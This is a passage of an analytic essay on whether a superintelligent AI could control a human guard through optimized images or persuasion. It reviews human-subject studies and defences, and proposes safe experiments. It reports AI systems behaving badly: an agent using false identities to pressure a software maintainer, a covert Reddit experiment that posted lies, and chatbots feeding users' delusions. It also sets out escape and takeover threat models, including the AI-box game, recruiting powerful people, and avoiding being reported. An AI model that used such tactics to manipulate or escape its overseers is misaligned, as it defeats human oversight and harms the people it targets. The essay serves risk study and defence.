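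So an attacker could learn a fair amount about someone's visual cortex in an hour, if that person agreed to lie still in a scanner. But even the fully trained model's predictions had an average correlation of only 0.37 with the measured responses (1 would be perfect), partly because the measurements are noisy. The model predicts visual responses, not decisions, and it was tested on four people.

### Differences between people and between repeats

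People respond less consistently to the same picture than a network with fixed weights, which normally gives the same answer every time. In experiments where people must say which of two noisy displays contains a faint signal, they typically give the same answer to a repeated pair only about three times in four, compared with half the time if they guessed at random.

This inconsistency limits how well any model can predict a single choice. Suppose someone favours one answer to each pair of displays with probability q. The two answers match if the person gives the favoured answer both times or the other answer both times, so the probability of a match is

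q² + (1 − q)²

If two answers to the same question agree 75% of the time, each has about an 85% chance of being the favoured answer. Even a model that always predicted the favoured answer would then be wrong about 15% of the time. People are much more consistent when the answer is obvious, so this limit on prediction matters most for faint effects, such as those of near-invisible alterations.

Some of the variation comes from changes within the brain that take a fraction of a second. *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning* links perceptual sensitivity to the phase of the alpha rhythm, a brain wave that repeats about ten times a second. An attacker who recorded the rhythm might be able to time an image to match it, but the images in a video sent in advance would appear at arbitrary points in the cycle. Over longer periods, the guard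 tires, learns and gets bored with images he has seen before.

In narrow tasks, a model can still predict a person's answers nearly as well as the person's inconsistency allows. *Modeling second-order boundary perception* trained models on each person's answers to 3,000 pictures in a task about finding boundaries between textures, then tested them on 1,000 other pictures that the person had judged twice. The better models agreed with the person nearly as often as the person agreed with themselves. Only five people took part, but the result suggests that inconsistency need not prevent an attacker from building a good surrogate of one person for one simple judgement.

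Differences between people are a separate obstacle, because a face that reassures one guard might look sly to another. People differ even in basic sensations. When people adjust coloured lights until two patches match, one person's settings vary between attempts about half as much as settings vary between people, according to *Statistical properties of color matching functions* (2020). People also differ in how they read faces. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) collected 22,450 judgements from 66 people about 1,678 generated faces with ambiguous expressions, and proposes that people differ in where they place the boundaries between emotions.

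A surrogate trained on other people can therefore capture only what they share with the target, though that can still be most of what matters. Wei and colleagues measured how well a network's uncertainty about a digit matched how much people disagreed about it. For one network, the correlation rose from 0.08 before training on human answers to 0.74 after training on a large group's answers. Training on one person's own answers gave a smaller gain, mostly on the most ambiguous digits.

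These results come from simple judgements about what a picture shows. Decisions such as whether to unlock a door depend much more on memories, loyalties and plans, which vary greatly from person to person. A surrogate that predicts how the guard reads digits may be very bad at predicting when he will disobey orders.

### Getting the input into the brain

A picture reaches a person through a screen, a room and a pair of eyes, each of which changes it, whereas a file can be fed to a network unchanged. Ng, Pham and colleagues, in *Internal noise may not be so internal*, point out that every eye has some uncorrected focusing error, which degrades the image before the brain processes it. Two people looking at the same screen therefore receive slightly different images, and the image each receives changes if they take off their glasses.

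The direction of gaze matters even more. A square picture 30 centimetres wide, viewed from 60 centimetres away, spans about 28 degrees, but only about the central five degrees of vision are sharp, so the eye sees about 3% of the picture in full detail at any moment. People move their eyes around three times a second, and the attacker cannot know in advance where they will look. An eye tracker would let the attacker redraw the picture after each movement. Without one, the pattern has to either be coarse enough to work away from the centre of gaze or work wherever the viewer looks.

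Distance removes fine detail too. Someone with normal vision can distinguish about 60 pixels per degree. If the picture is 224 pixels wide, moving the viewer back to six metres squeezes about 78 pixels into each degree, and the finest patterns blur into grey. Image and video compression also saves space by storing fine detail less accurately than broad shapes, which can erase a faint, fine pattern completely.

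Choosing the model of screen a person uses may not be enough to deliver a controlling input. In *Is there a relationship between Mean Opinion Score and Just Noticeable Difference?* (2026), 20 people judged picture quality on home televisions. People in the same home tended to give similar judgments, but people with the same model of television in different homes did not. This suggests that viewing conditions matter more than the type of display. The evidence is weak because people who shared a home were often couples, who may have had similar habits.

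Attackers can plan for much of this distortion, as they have done with printers and cameras. They simulate many screens, distances and directions of gaze, and keep only changes that work in most of these conditions. This rules out the fine patterns that give attacks on classifiers much of their power. The remaining patterns are larger and coarser, so a viewer is more likely to notice them.

Even a perfectly displayed image has no effect if the guard is looking at his phone. Zheng and Meister note that people take in very little outside the focus of their attention and can miss conspicuous things. An image that worked within a fifth of a second would leave him no time to look away. Gaziv and colleagues changed what people saw in that time, but nobody has shown that an image can trigger an act that quickly. A ten-minute video would give the attacker far more material, but it would have to hold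 the guard's attention throughout. He can hear a sound wherever he is looking, but he can turn it off or leave the room, and echoes and background noise alter it before it reaches him.

### Simple defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to let an AI communicate only in plain text. Software that the AI doesn't control would choose the font, size and colours, and reject unusual symbols that could form pictures. A page of 3,000 characters carries about 3,000 bits, at one bit per character, while an uncompressed 224 by 224 pixel photograph takes 1.2 million. Limiting the AI to text therefore removes nearly all the room for a hidden sensory pattern. It does much less against persuasion and lies, which need only words. It would also stop the AI from drawing diagrams, marking up medical scans or speaking to somebody who can't read, and companies that sell image and video generators would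 have little reason to accept it.

Adding random noise to every picture would keep these uses but defend poorly against an attack. Random changes mostly cancel out, so noise as faint as the attack would leave almost all of the attack's effect intact. Noise strong enough to overwhelm the attack would also ruin the picture. Blurring or resizing the picture works better against fine patterns because it removes them, but an attacker who expects this can switch to coarser ones.

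A more drastic method is to have a trusted program reduce the picture to a short description and a rough outline, and a trusted image generator make a new picture from these. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites work that reconstructs realistic images in roughly this way from 0.003 bits per pixel. That is about 150 bits for a 224 by 224 picture, which leaves very little room for anything hidden. But the generator has to invent most of the detail. This may be acceptable for a holiday scene, but it would make an X-ray or a map dangerously misleading. Redrawing would also preserve a threatening face, or any other content that affects people because they recognise it.

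Organisations can also require several people to approve any dangerous act. If an image had a 1% chance of controlling each viewer, independently, the chance that it controlled three approvers would be one in a million. If it worked because of something all three had in common, the chance could be close to 1%, and the extra viewers would add almost no protection. It would be safer if at least one approver never saw the image and received only a written request. The main drawbacks of requiring several approvals are wages and delay. Having more viewers would also expose more people to an image that harms them instead of directing them, such as one that causes seizures.

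Another option is to withhold data from the AI on whether people clicked, kept watching or obeyed, so that it can't use their responses to improve its next image. This would cost a laboratory little but a social media company a great deal, because the company's business depends on measuring responses.

### What greater intelligence could change

A more intelligent attacker could search much more efficiently, but not without limit. Take the 1,000 images again, and suppose that exactly one of them works, that the attacker has no idea which, and that every answer favours the target with a probability of either 50% or 52%. Identifying one image out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits. Even with the best possible design, each answer supplies at most about 0.00029 bits, so the attacker needs at least

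10 / 0.00029 ≈ 35,000 answers

or about 19 hours at two seconds each. Testing the images one at a time took 4.9 million answers. A superintelligence might close much of that gap, for example by blending many images together and testing the blends, if the working image kept its effect when blended. But no method could reliably find it with far fewer than 35,000 answers under these assumptions.

The attacker's best hope is to change the assumptions, for example with a theory of how people make decisions that could rule out most of the images before anyone saw them. If the theory also led to an image that made the desired choice 60% likely, the minimum needed to find that image among 1,000 would fall to about 1,400 answers, or three quarters of an hour. A superintelligence could also learn without running new trials by using existing recordings, including years of data on which videos people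 watched and what they did next.

A superintelligence could not recover information that never reached it, such as a difference between two guards' brains that had never affected anything it observed. It also could not restore detail that the guard's eye had blurred away, or make him see a screen he wasn't looking at. Better cameras, brain scans or control over his surroundings would ease some of these limits, but the superintelligence would have to get them first.

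## What persuasion by AI achieves in comparison

An AI trying to get the guard to unlock the door could also talk to him. It would not need to scan his brain or show him a million pictures, and it could change its approach after every answer he gave. In October 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would become superhumanly persuasive well before it was superhuman in general intelligence (quoted in Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). Researchers have since tested chatbots on tens of thousands of people, so there is far more evidence about persuasion than about control through the senses.

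### Chatbots against champion debaters

Some of the best evidence comes from *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 paid participants recruited online. They preregistered all four, recording their plans before collecting the data, which made it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

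In the first three experiments, each volunteer rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with a persuader, and then rated the proposal again. The persuader was either an AI or a person, and nobody told the volunteer which. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, and the researchers measured how much further the persuaders moved people's ratings than this chat did.

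The human persuaders had many advantages. One group consisted of the best performers from a three-week tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another consisted of 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the proposals they thought they could argue best and were paid to research them for about eight hours. The professional canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The most persuasive person in each group won £1,000.

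| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best of the tournament | 87 | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Saw the proposals a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Chose the proposals and researched them | 8.3 | 4.6 |
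| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AIs moved people by about 13 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a score for each human persuader, and the highest was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI average in the same experiments. Their method pulls individual scores towards the group's average, which could hide an exceptional persuader. But when they removed that adjustment, no more people appeared to beat the AI than would be expected by chance.

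A shift of 13 points is a change in the average rating on a 100-point scale, not the percentage of people who changed sides, so it isn't directly comparable with the few percentage points by which altered photographs bias people's choices. The experiments also asked about very different things. The photographs affected which of two omelettes looked more like a cat, while the chatbots changed opinions on public policy that people may have held for years.

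### More claims in less time

The coaching tool let debaters read the instructions of the AI that had beaten them, practise against it, and see what it would have written in their place at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards their messages were 19% longer, and they made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their average effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily have been chance (p = 0.20).

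Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages made much more difference. In the first experiment, the debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AIs wrote 294 words in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore made some of the AIs write about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before replying. These AIs did as well as the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

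The unrestricted AIs were probably more persuasive because they gave people more information. The limits cut checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Volunteers' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell by nearly 12 points, while their ratings of how well the persuader understood them fell by about 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved.

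That correlation is impressive, but it alone cannot show that the claims persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the slower AI also seemed more human and gave people more time to think of objections. The chat software slowed the human persuaders too, because it did not let them paste in prepared text or start typing before the volunteer had replied. A campaigner with good prepared answers might close some of the gap.

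The tie at equal speed suggests that the AIs had not discovered special phrases that affect people as adversarial examples affect a classifier. They won by giving ordinary reasons faster than a person can type. However, the researchers were not looking for such phrases, and had told the AIs to concentrate on information.

The volunteers could also hardly have checked every claim, since 37 claims in 14 minutes is one every 23 seconds. Volunteers whose partner made a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to think the partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05), and false claims were about as closely linked to changes of opinion as true ones. Where the claims were false, the AI's success looks more like manipulation.

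### Donations, and what remained months later

The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus each volunteer gave to the charity Save the Children after talking to a human canvasser or an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited the 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023.

The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, compared with a conversation about something else. The paper's first version describes the AI as nearly three times as effective, but the revised figures make it slightly more than three times. The multiple is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. But the 14.7 pence difference between the AI and the canvassers is very unlikely to be due to chance. About six more people in every hundred gave something after talking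 to the AI than after talking to a canvasser.

Writing for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) objects in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that fractions of a pound may be a poor guide to real donations. The volunteers were also giving away a bonus from the study rather than money they already had, and the canvassers, who normally talk to people, had to type. The result still shows that an AI can change what some people do, at least when the act is harmless and costs them less than a pound.

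People's opinions don't reliably predict such acts. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues report that an AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that conversations full of information are less effective at getting people to act. For the donation experiment, they therefore told the AI to explain what a gift would achieve. An AI that has convinced the guard that locked doors are a bad policy may still be far from getting him to unlock one.

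In September 2026 the researchers contacted the volunteers again. Among the 2,782 people who re-rated the policy proposals, typically ten months after their conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 could have been chance. Volunteers from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after the first, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

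One conversation can have an effect that lasts most of a year, which is unusual, but only about a seventh of the effect remained by then. Lasting obedience would need an effect that hardly faded. Frequent conversations might keep renewing the effect, though Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this, and many people already talk to the same chatbot every day.

### Elections and earlier studies

Two large sets of experiments, published in *Nature* and *Science* in December 2025, found that chatbots could change political opinions. In the *Nature* experiments, voters in the United States, Canada and Poland talked to a chatbot that supported one of the leading candidates in a national election. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that Donald Trump's supporters moved almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. Opposition supporters in Canada and Poland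 moved up to ten points.

David Rand, a senior author on the papers, said that about one person in 25 in the United States changed the candidate they intended to vote for, as did roughly one in ten in Canada and Poland. He added that an intention is not a vote. The chatbots mostly argued politely and cited evidence, and they were far less persuasive when the researchers told them not to use facts. The conversations had a stronger effect than traditional video advertisements, according to Simon.

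The *Science* study involved more than 42,000 people in Britain and 19 language models. Simon reports an average shift of around 10 points. Conversations were 41% to 52% more effective than single written messages, depending on the model, but tailoring the arguments to someone's attitudes and demographics added little. That result is only weak evidence against Sohl-Dickstein's fear of a feed made for one particular brain, because a short profile of someone's age and politics contains much less information than years of their online history.

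Pictures and a voice might also make an AI more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text, but they cite recent research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text. That research used ordinary videos, so it doesn't show how persuasive an optimized video would be.

An earlier analysis by Hölbling and colleagues in 2025 combined seven studies and found no significant difference between the persuasiveness of language models and people. Results varied greatly between the studies. Tadepalli attributes most of this variation to the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message, but these influences are hard to separate with only seven studies. The average also mixes older and newer models, so it doesn't contradict the later finding that recent models are more persuasive than experts in conversation.

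#### Does it matter that people know it is an AI?

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people argued back less and changed their opinions more when they thought they were talking to an AI rather than a person. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to a chatbot and others that they were talking to a person.

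Tomaino attributes this to people seeing little point in arguing with something whose position they assume is fixed. That is plausible for exercise, where little depends on who is right. People may be more guarded when they suspect the machine is biased. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting misconceptions about economics when people thought it was politically biased. A guard who knows that an AI is trying to get the door opened has an even better reason to distrust it.

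### Why has it not changed elections?

Tadepalli looked for the influence of chatbots outside experiments, in the US midterm elections of November 2026, and found almost none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on advertisements made with AI. Republicans did about 90% of that spending and lost heavily, and polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. If the advertisements had changed many minds, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted.

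This is weak evidence about chatbots, because an advertisement made with AI cannot answer a voter's objections. The Republicans might also have lost by more without the advertisements. The few campaigns that sent voters text messages from a chatbot are a better comparison. In one, only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, but 10 to 20% of those who did kept the conversation going for an hour or more, compared with 14 minutes in a typical experiment.

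The low response rate can explain the missing effect even if the experiments are right. Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 voters and 1.7% of them reply. If one in 25 of those then changes their vote, as in the American experiment, the campaign gains

100,000 × 0.017 × 0.04 = 68 votes

Nobody could detect 68 votes in a poll that was wrong by four points. The chatbot may have been as persuasive as in the laboratory, but almost nobody engaged with it.

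Simon also thinks that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. Researchers pay volunteers to read long messages, but a voter can delete a text without opening it. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with AI would cost $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 with traditional methods. That would be a useful but modest saving for a campaign.

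Foreign propaganda has done no better. OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used ChatGPT covered five of them, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread, according to Tadepalli. Many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But the report covers only operations that OpenAI caught, and it might have missed subtler ones.

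Linch weighs the same conflict and concludes that current AI is somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion. This seems to contradict Hackenburg and colleagues, but Linch defines persuasion much more broadly, to include capturing attention, building relationships and founding new ideologies. By that definition, an AI could easily argue better than a professional and still be less persuasive overall, if it is worse at finding people to argue with.

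One covert experiment was more successful. OpenAI had estimated that GPT-4o's arguments were better than about 78% of the arguments people wrote on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to challenge their opinions. When researchers in Zurich secretly let the same model post there, its accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. The posts contained lies, including claims that one account belonged to a rape victim and another to a trauma counsellor.

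Linch considers this more realistic than ordinary experiments, because somebody who uses AI for harm will probably lie too. That is a fair point, and ethical experiments may therefore underestimate what an unscrupulous AI could do. But people who post on that forum are asking strangers to change their views, so the AI did not have to win their attention. OpenAI's figure is also based on contractors' ratings of arguments, and the Zurich figure on changed opinions, so lying may not explain the difference between them.

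### The keeper who let the AI out

Changing people's opinions is still very different from getting the guard to break his orders. A closer parallel is a role-play that Eliezer Yudkowsky first ran in 2002. He played a superintelligence that was locked inside a computer and could only type, and each volunteer played a keeper who could release it. The volunteers had said beforehand that no argument would make them release it.

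The keeper had to keep talking for at least two hours, but could refuse to release Yudkowsky for any reason or none. Yudkowsky could not offer real money for his release, and tricking the keeper into typing the words that would free him did not count. Both volunteers who played in 2002 let him out. He later played three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two. The players agreed to keep the conversations secret, so nobody else knows what he said.

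These games show that some people who feel sure they could never be talked into something are wrong, which is evidence against relying on a confident guard. The games also make Caplan's certainty about ten words less reassuring when the conversation can last two hours.

But the games are poor evidence about real keepers. There were only five, the keepers were volunteers who found the challenge interesting, and no real AI was released when they gave in. A keeper might have let the AI out to make other people take the danger seriously, which would be a good reason only in a game. A real keeper could also end the conversation, ask a colleague for advice or wait a day before deciding. The keepers who gave in did so voluntarily, so even if a real keeper did the same, it would be persuasion or manipulation rather than control through the senses.

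### Long attachments to chatbots

Some people have let a chatbot influence them for much longer than two hours. They may fall in love with it, or become convinced that the two of them have made a great discovery. Some have lost their jobs, marriages or lives. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) use the term "delusional spirals" for episodes in which the user's and the chatbot's worrying behaviours reinforce each other over time. Futurism reports that people in such spirals tend to spend an extraordinary number of hours talking to the chatbot.

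In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed.

Such cases resemble lasting obedience more than anything in the experiments does, because the effects can last for months and the person may act in ways that shock everybody who knows them. However, nobody is directing the person toward a chosen act. Chail told the chatbot about his plan and it encouraged him, but nobody had chosen the castle as a target and designed a chatbot to send him there. In many spirals, the chatbot agrees with and elaborates on what the user already believes, so the outcome depends heavily on who the user is.

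Futurism describes work by the psychologist Nicholls and colleagues, who tested several chatbots under identical conditions. Some reinforced a user's delusions, while others kept an independent view and stepped in appropriately. Developers can therefore reduce the harm, but an attacker could choose or train a model that makes it worse. We don't know how well an attacker could steer someone in a delusional spiral towards a particular act. Nobody has published an experiment testing this, and running one would be grossly unethical.

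Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so even a very rare reaction affects many of them. If an AI needed someone to run errands and anyone would do, it could wait for the most susceptible users, but it could not count on the guard being one of them.

### An agent with false identities

A software maintainer decides which changes go into a program that other people rely on, a job much like the guard's. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal over many steps, had used false identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused.

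This was manipulation. Using several false identities can also make it seem that many people agree, which no single honest speaker could do. The maintainer could keep the agent from reaching its goal just by doing nothing. The guard has the same advantage if the door is already locked.

One refusal is little evidence of how often this kind of pressure works. The agent's attempt is still worrying because copies of an agent could pressure thousands of maintainers at once, and might need only one who is tired, new to the job or eager to help.

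### Would a few powerful people be enough?

The essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI would not need to control everybody or be vastly more persuasive than people. Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon gained enormous power with human abilities. A superintelligence could therefore pick an ambitious person and help them take over a country, or support several such people and drop those who made no progress. A modern dictator would have enough power to build whatever factories or weapons the AI wanted.

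The essay also proposes a quicker route through the leaders of AI companies. They already expect AI to turn out well and, like anyone else, tend to think highly of what they have made. An AI that won over one of them might be able to hide malicious code in software that the company's models write for customers, and to reach nearly a billion people through the company's chatbot. The head of a company might also talk to an AI every day for years, which would give it far more opportunity to persuade than a 14-minute conversation with a stranger.

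The essay was a reply to a friend who thinks that societies are hard to take over because they react. A computer may stay vulnerable to the same attack until somebody changes its software, but people notice when something strange happens, warn each other and push back. Rivals also already compete for power, so one of them would probably have used any easy way to seize it.

Both have some historical support. Revolutions do happen, and some dictators have kept power until they died. But the famous cases are the successes, and the essay concedes that most people with such ambitions fail. It responds that an AI could keep trying until a crisis gave it an opportunity, and that AI itself may cause one by putting many people out of work.

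How well repeated attempts would work depends on what happens when they fail. Suppose each person the AI approaches has a probability s of agreeing to help and a probability r of reporting it, and otherwise does nothing. If one helper is enough and one report ends the attempt, the probability that the AI finds a helper before somebody reports it is

s / (s + r)

Suppose an AI succeeds if one person agrees to help it before anyone reports it. If 1% of people agree and 10% report it, it succeeds about 9% of the time, however many people it could approach. If only 0.1% report it, it succeeds about 91% of the time without being any more persuasive. This example is simplified, since people might ignore the first report and one helper might not be enough. But slightly superhuman persuasion could be either harmless or disastrous, depending on how often people report the AI. An AI that seems to be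 a pleasant and useful adviser may give people nothing to report, unlike one that presses them openly.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that society's reaction might fail for a related reason. An AI could influence a leader's allies, voters and social media feeds as well as the leader, so the people who ought to warn others might get their information from the same AI. Humans have often been slow to change their minds when everyone they trust agrees with them. A second AI might expose the first one's lies, but only if the two were not working together and people could tell which was right.

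None of the experiments comes close to testing this. Their volunteers talked to an AI once about an issue that somebody else had chosen, and the most they could lose was a pound. A leader deciding whether to give an AI more authority has much more at stake and usually has advisers, but may also have spent years learning to trust the AI. A leader who gave in would probably believe they had good reasons, and some of those reasons might be true.

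## What experiments would show that either route is possible

In most experiments so far, people lost nothing by choosing the altered picture or agreeing with the chatbot. To test for control, an experiment has to give people something they want to keep, such as money, and measure whether a picture or a conversation makes them give it up.

### What would count at each grade

| Grade | Sensory input | Persuasion |
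|---|---|---|
| Misperception | New viewers name the chosen thing more often than they do with a sham picture | People misdescribe a clear picture after an AI argues that it shows something else |
| Involuntary bodily reaction | Heart rate, pupils or muscles change as predicted while people try to prevent it | The words cause the same change, but only in people who understand the language |
| Biased choice | More people choose the target when the options matter to them | More people choose the target than after a conversation about something else |
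| Specified act | Most new people do one act that the researchers fixed beforehand, although they are paid not to | Most people do one costly act that they had said they would refuse |
| Lasting obedience | Weeks after the last showing, people still follow new instructions that cost them money | Weeks after the last conversation, people still do so |

Altered photographs have already passed the test for misperception, and flashing lights have passed the test for bodily reactions. Chatbots have biased people's choices by raising small donations. No experiment has passed the test for a specified act or lasting obedience by either route. The people who agreed to release Yudkowsky when he played a confined AI came closest, but they were playing a game.

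The threshold of "most people" is a judgement, and an input that worked on one person in twenty would still be alarming. Researchers should therefore also report the share of people who complied.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

A sham is a picture or sound that matches the real one in ordinary properties, such as brightness, contrast and loudness, but lacks the pattern that supposedly causes the effect. An upside-down copy of the picture can serve as a sham, as flipped alterations did in earlier experiments. Playing a sound backwards keeps its overall loudness and mix of frequencies, but it turns a sudden start into a sudden stop, so it would be a poor sham for a sound that might startle people.

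The picture must also not carry a readable message. Faint letters spelling "press left", or a face glancing to the left, would work through their meaning. Separate volunteers could check for this by describing the picture and guessing which button it favours. Guesses that do not differ significantly from chance would not rule out a message, because a small group could easily miss a faint one.

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, dealt with the same problem when testing whether people notice that an image has been altered. They set a tolerance beforehand and required evidence that the ratings of altered and original images differed by less than that. They also screened participants for colour blindness and checked that they understood the task. In a test with 346 people, none of the six attack methods produced images that passed. Researchers running the button test might require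 evidence that between 45% and 55% of people guess "left". That would take about 860 people making one guess each, if the picture gives them no clue.

The final test needs people whose responses were not used to build the picture. The search keeps the pictures that score best, and some of those score well by luck, so the original viewers' results will exaggerate the effect.

Preregistration prevents a similar mistake in the analysis. The preregistered plan should state the main measure, the number of participants, the reasons for excluding any of them, and the result that would count as failure.

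A computer should run the sessions, since the experimenter's attitude strongly affected what people did in the hypnosis experiments. The researchers should also test people again weeks later, because a real effect can fade, as most of the chatbots' effect on political opinions did.

### Paying people to avoid a button

A harmless experiment could test whether a picture makes people act against their own interest. In each trial, a picture appears for one second, and the person then has half a second to press a left or a right button. They earn 2 pence every time they avoid the left one. Each person does 400 trials, half with the optimized picture and half with the same picture upside down, in random order. They must also report when a small dot on the screen changes colour, to show that they are still watching.

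Anyone who presses the right-hand button every time earns the full £8, so resisting takes no skill. Suppose people still press left by mistake in 2% of trials with the sham, which is close to the error rate in the go/no-go game. Altered photographs have biased answers by a few percentage points when nothing was at stake, so an effect of half a percentage point is plausible when money is at stake. It would raise left presses from 2% to 2.5%, or from four to five in 200 trials.

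The number of people needed is about

n = (2.8 × s / d)²

where d is the effect, s is the standard deviation across people of the difference between their two rates, and 2.8 gives 80% power at the 5% level. With 200 trials of each kind, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Allowing another 2 points for real differences between people gives s = √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5, so

n = (2.8 × 2.5 / 0.5)² = 196

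or about 200 people.

An image might also raise left presses just by distracting people. To test for this, the experimenters show another 200 people the same pictures but pay them to avoid the right button. A distracting image would make both groups press the wrong button more often, but an image that favours the left button would not increase right presses.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
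| Left presses rise among people avoiding left, and right presses don't rise among people avoiding right | The image biases choices in the intended direction, against a small incentive |
| Both groups make more mistakes | The image is distracting |
| The optimized image and the sham give the same rate | An average effect larger than about 0.35 points is unlikely for this image and payment |
| Left presses fall among people avoiding left | The result is chance, or the image has the opposite effect to the one intended |
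| Most people avoiding left press it in most trials, but only with the optimized image | The image produces a specified act, if another laboratory gets the same result |

A rise of half a percentage point would be an important discovery, but people would still avoid the left button 97.5% of the time. The same rise could also occur if everyone slipped slightly more often, or if one person in 200 pressed left every time and the image had no effect on the rest. To tell these apart, the researchers would have to look at each person's results and retest anyone who seemed unusually susceptible.

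They could then raise the payment to £1 for a few trials. If the effect disappeared, that would suggest people can resist the image when they care enough. If it stayed the same, that would be much more worrying, although pressing a button is still far simpler than unlocking a door and explaining why to a manager.

### The matching test for persuasion

To test persuasion, researchers could ask volunteers which of several harmless requests they would refuse, such as donating £20 to a campaign they oppose. Two weeks later, the researchers give £20 to those who said they would refuse to donate. Half of them then talk for 30 minutes with an AI that tries to change their minds without threats or bribes, while the other half talk with the same AI about something unrelated. The researchers then ask both groups to donate the money.

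The unrelated conversation is necessary because some people will agree to anything a researcher asks, whatever they said earlier. If 5% of the people who had that conversation gave the money away, the researchers would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15% in the other group. Winning over one extra person in ten would be impressive persuasion, but the AI still couldn't rely on any particular person to obey. If most people in the other group gave the money away, the result would meet the test for a specified act. If the two groups behaved alike, the AI would have shown no ability to overcome a refusal, though the experiment could have missed a small effect.

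The researchers could then show people a fact-checked transcript and let them reconsider. People who stuck with their decision would have examined the AI's reasons and accepted them, while anyone who took the money back after learning that the AI had lied would have been manipulated. At the end, the researchers would explain the experiment and return everyone's money.

Researchers could use the same request to test a picture. New volunteers would see either an optimized image or its sham, then choose between buttons marked "keep" and "give." This would show whether the picture or the conversation was better at getting people to give.

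### What animals and encoding models could settle

A monkey could do a version of the button test for juice, with thousands of trials a day for months. Electrodes could also show how a successful image worked. It might change how much the monkey valued the left button, or only make its eyes and hand move to the left. A reliable effect would show that vision can override a learned preference in at least one primate. It wouldn't show that the same image would affect people, or that any image could overcome a person's loyalties and plans.

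Failure in monkeys would be weaker evidence about people, because monkeys' brains and reasons for acting differ from ours. Experiments on animals also can't test persuasion, because animals can't evaluate an argument.

Researchers can use encoding models to find candidate images with little effort and to test some ideas about which brain states images can produce. If a search of a good model finds no image that raises activity at one site while keeping it low at neighbouring sites, images may be unable to produce that state, or the model may be wrong. Models of the eye can show more firmly which details never reach the brain. Neither kind of model can show whether someone would obey an order.

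### What ethics rules out

Researchers can't ethically try to make someone attack a stranger, and they can't show a potentially harmful image to people who haven't agreed to take part. Volunteers who have agreed usually assume that the experiment is safe, which made the hypnosis results hard to interpret. The button test partly avoids this problem because participants know they lose money by pressing left, so they have a reason to resist even if they trust the researchers.

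Lasting obedience is harder to study, but a mild version might be acceptable. Volunteers could receive a trivial request each day for several weeks, such as sending a photograph of a spoon, and lose £1 whenever they comply. An effect that persisted despite the losses would be extraordinary, but it would not show that people would obey instructions to hurt someone.

A successful image would be dangerous, so the researchers should decide in advance when to stop, perhaps as soon as anyone presses left in more than half of the first 50 optimized trials. They should also not publish the image. Withholding it would make the result harder to check, so a second laboratory would need supervised access.

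### Why failure today is weak evidence

If today's systems fail these tests, the result says a lot about today's systems and much less about a superintelligence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a controlling image exists. Let q be that probability and f the chance that today's search would find such an image if there were one. After the search fails, the probability becomes

q(1 − f) / (1 − qf)

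If today's search had a 1% chance of finding such an image, assuming one exists, its failure would lower the probability that one exists from 10% to 9.9%. If the search had a 90% chance, failure would lower it to 1.1%. We don't know the actual chance, but there are so many possible images that a high value would be hard to defend.

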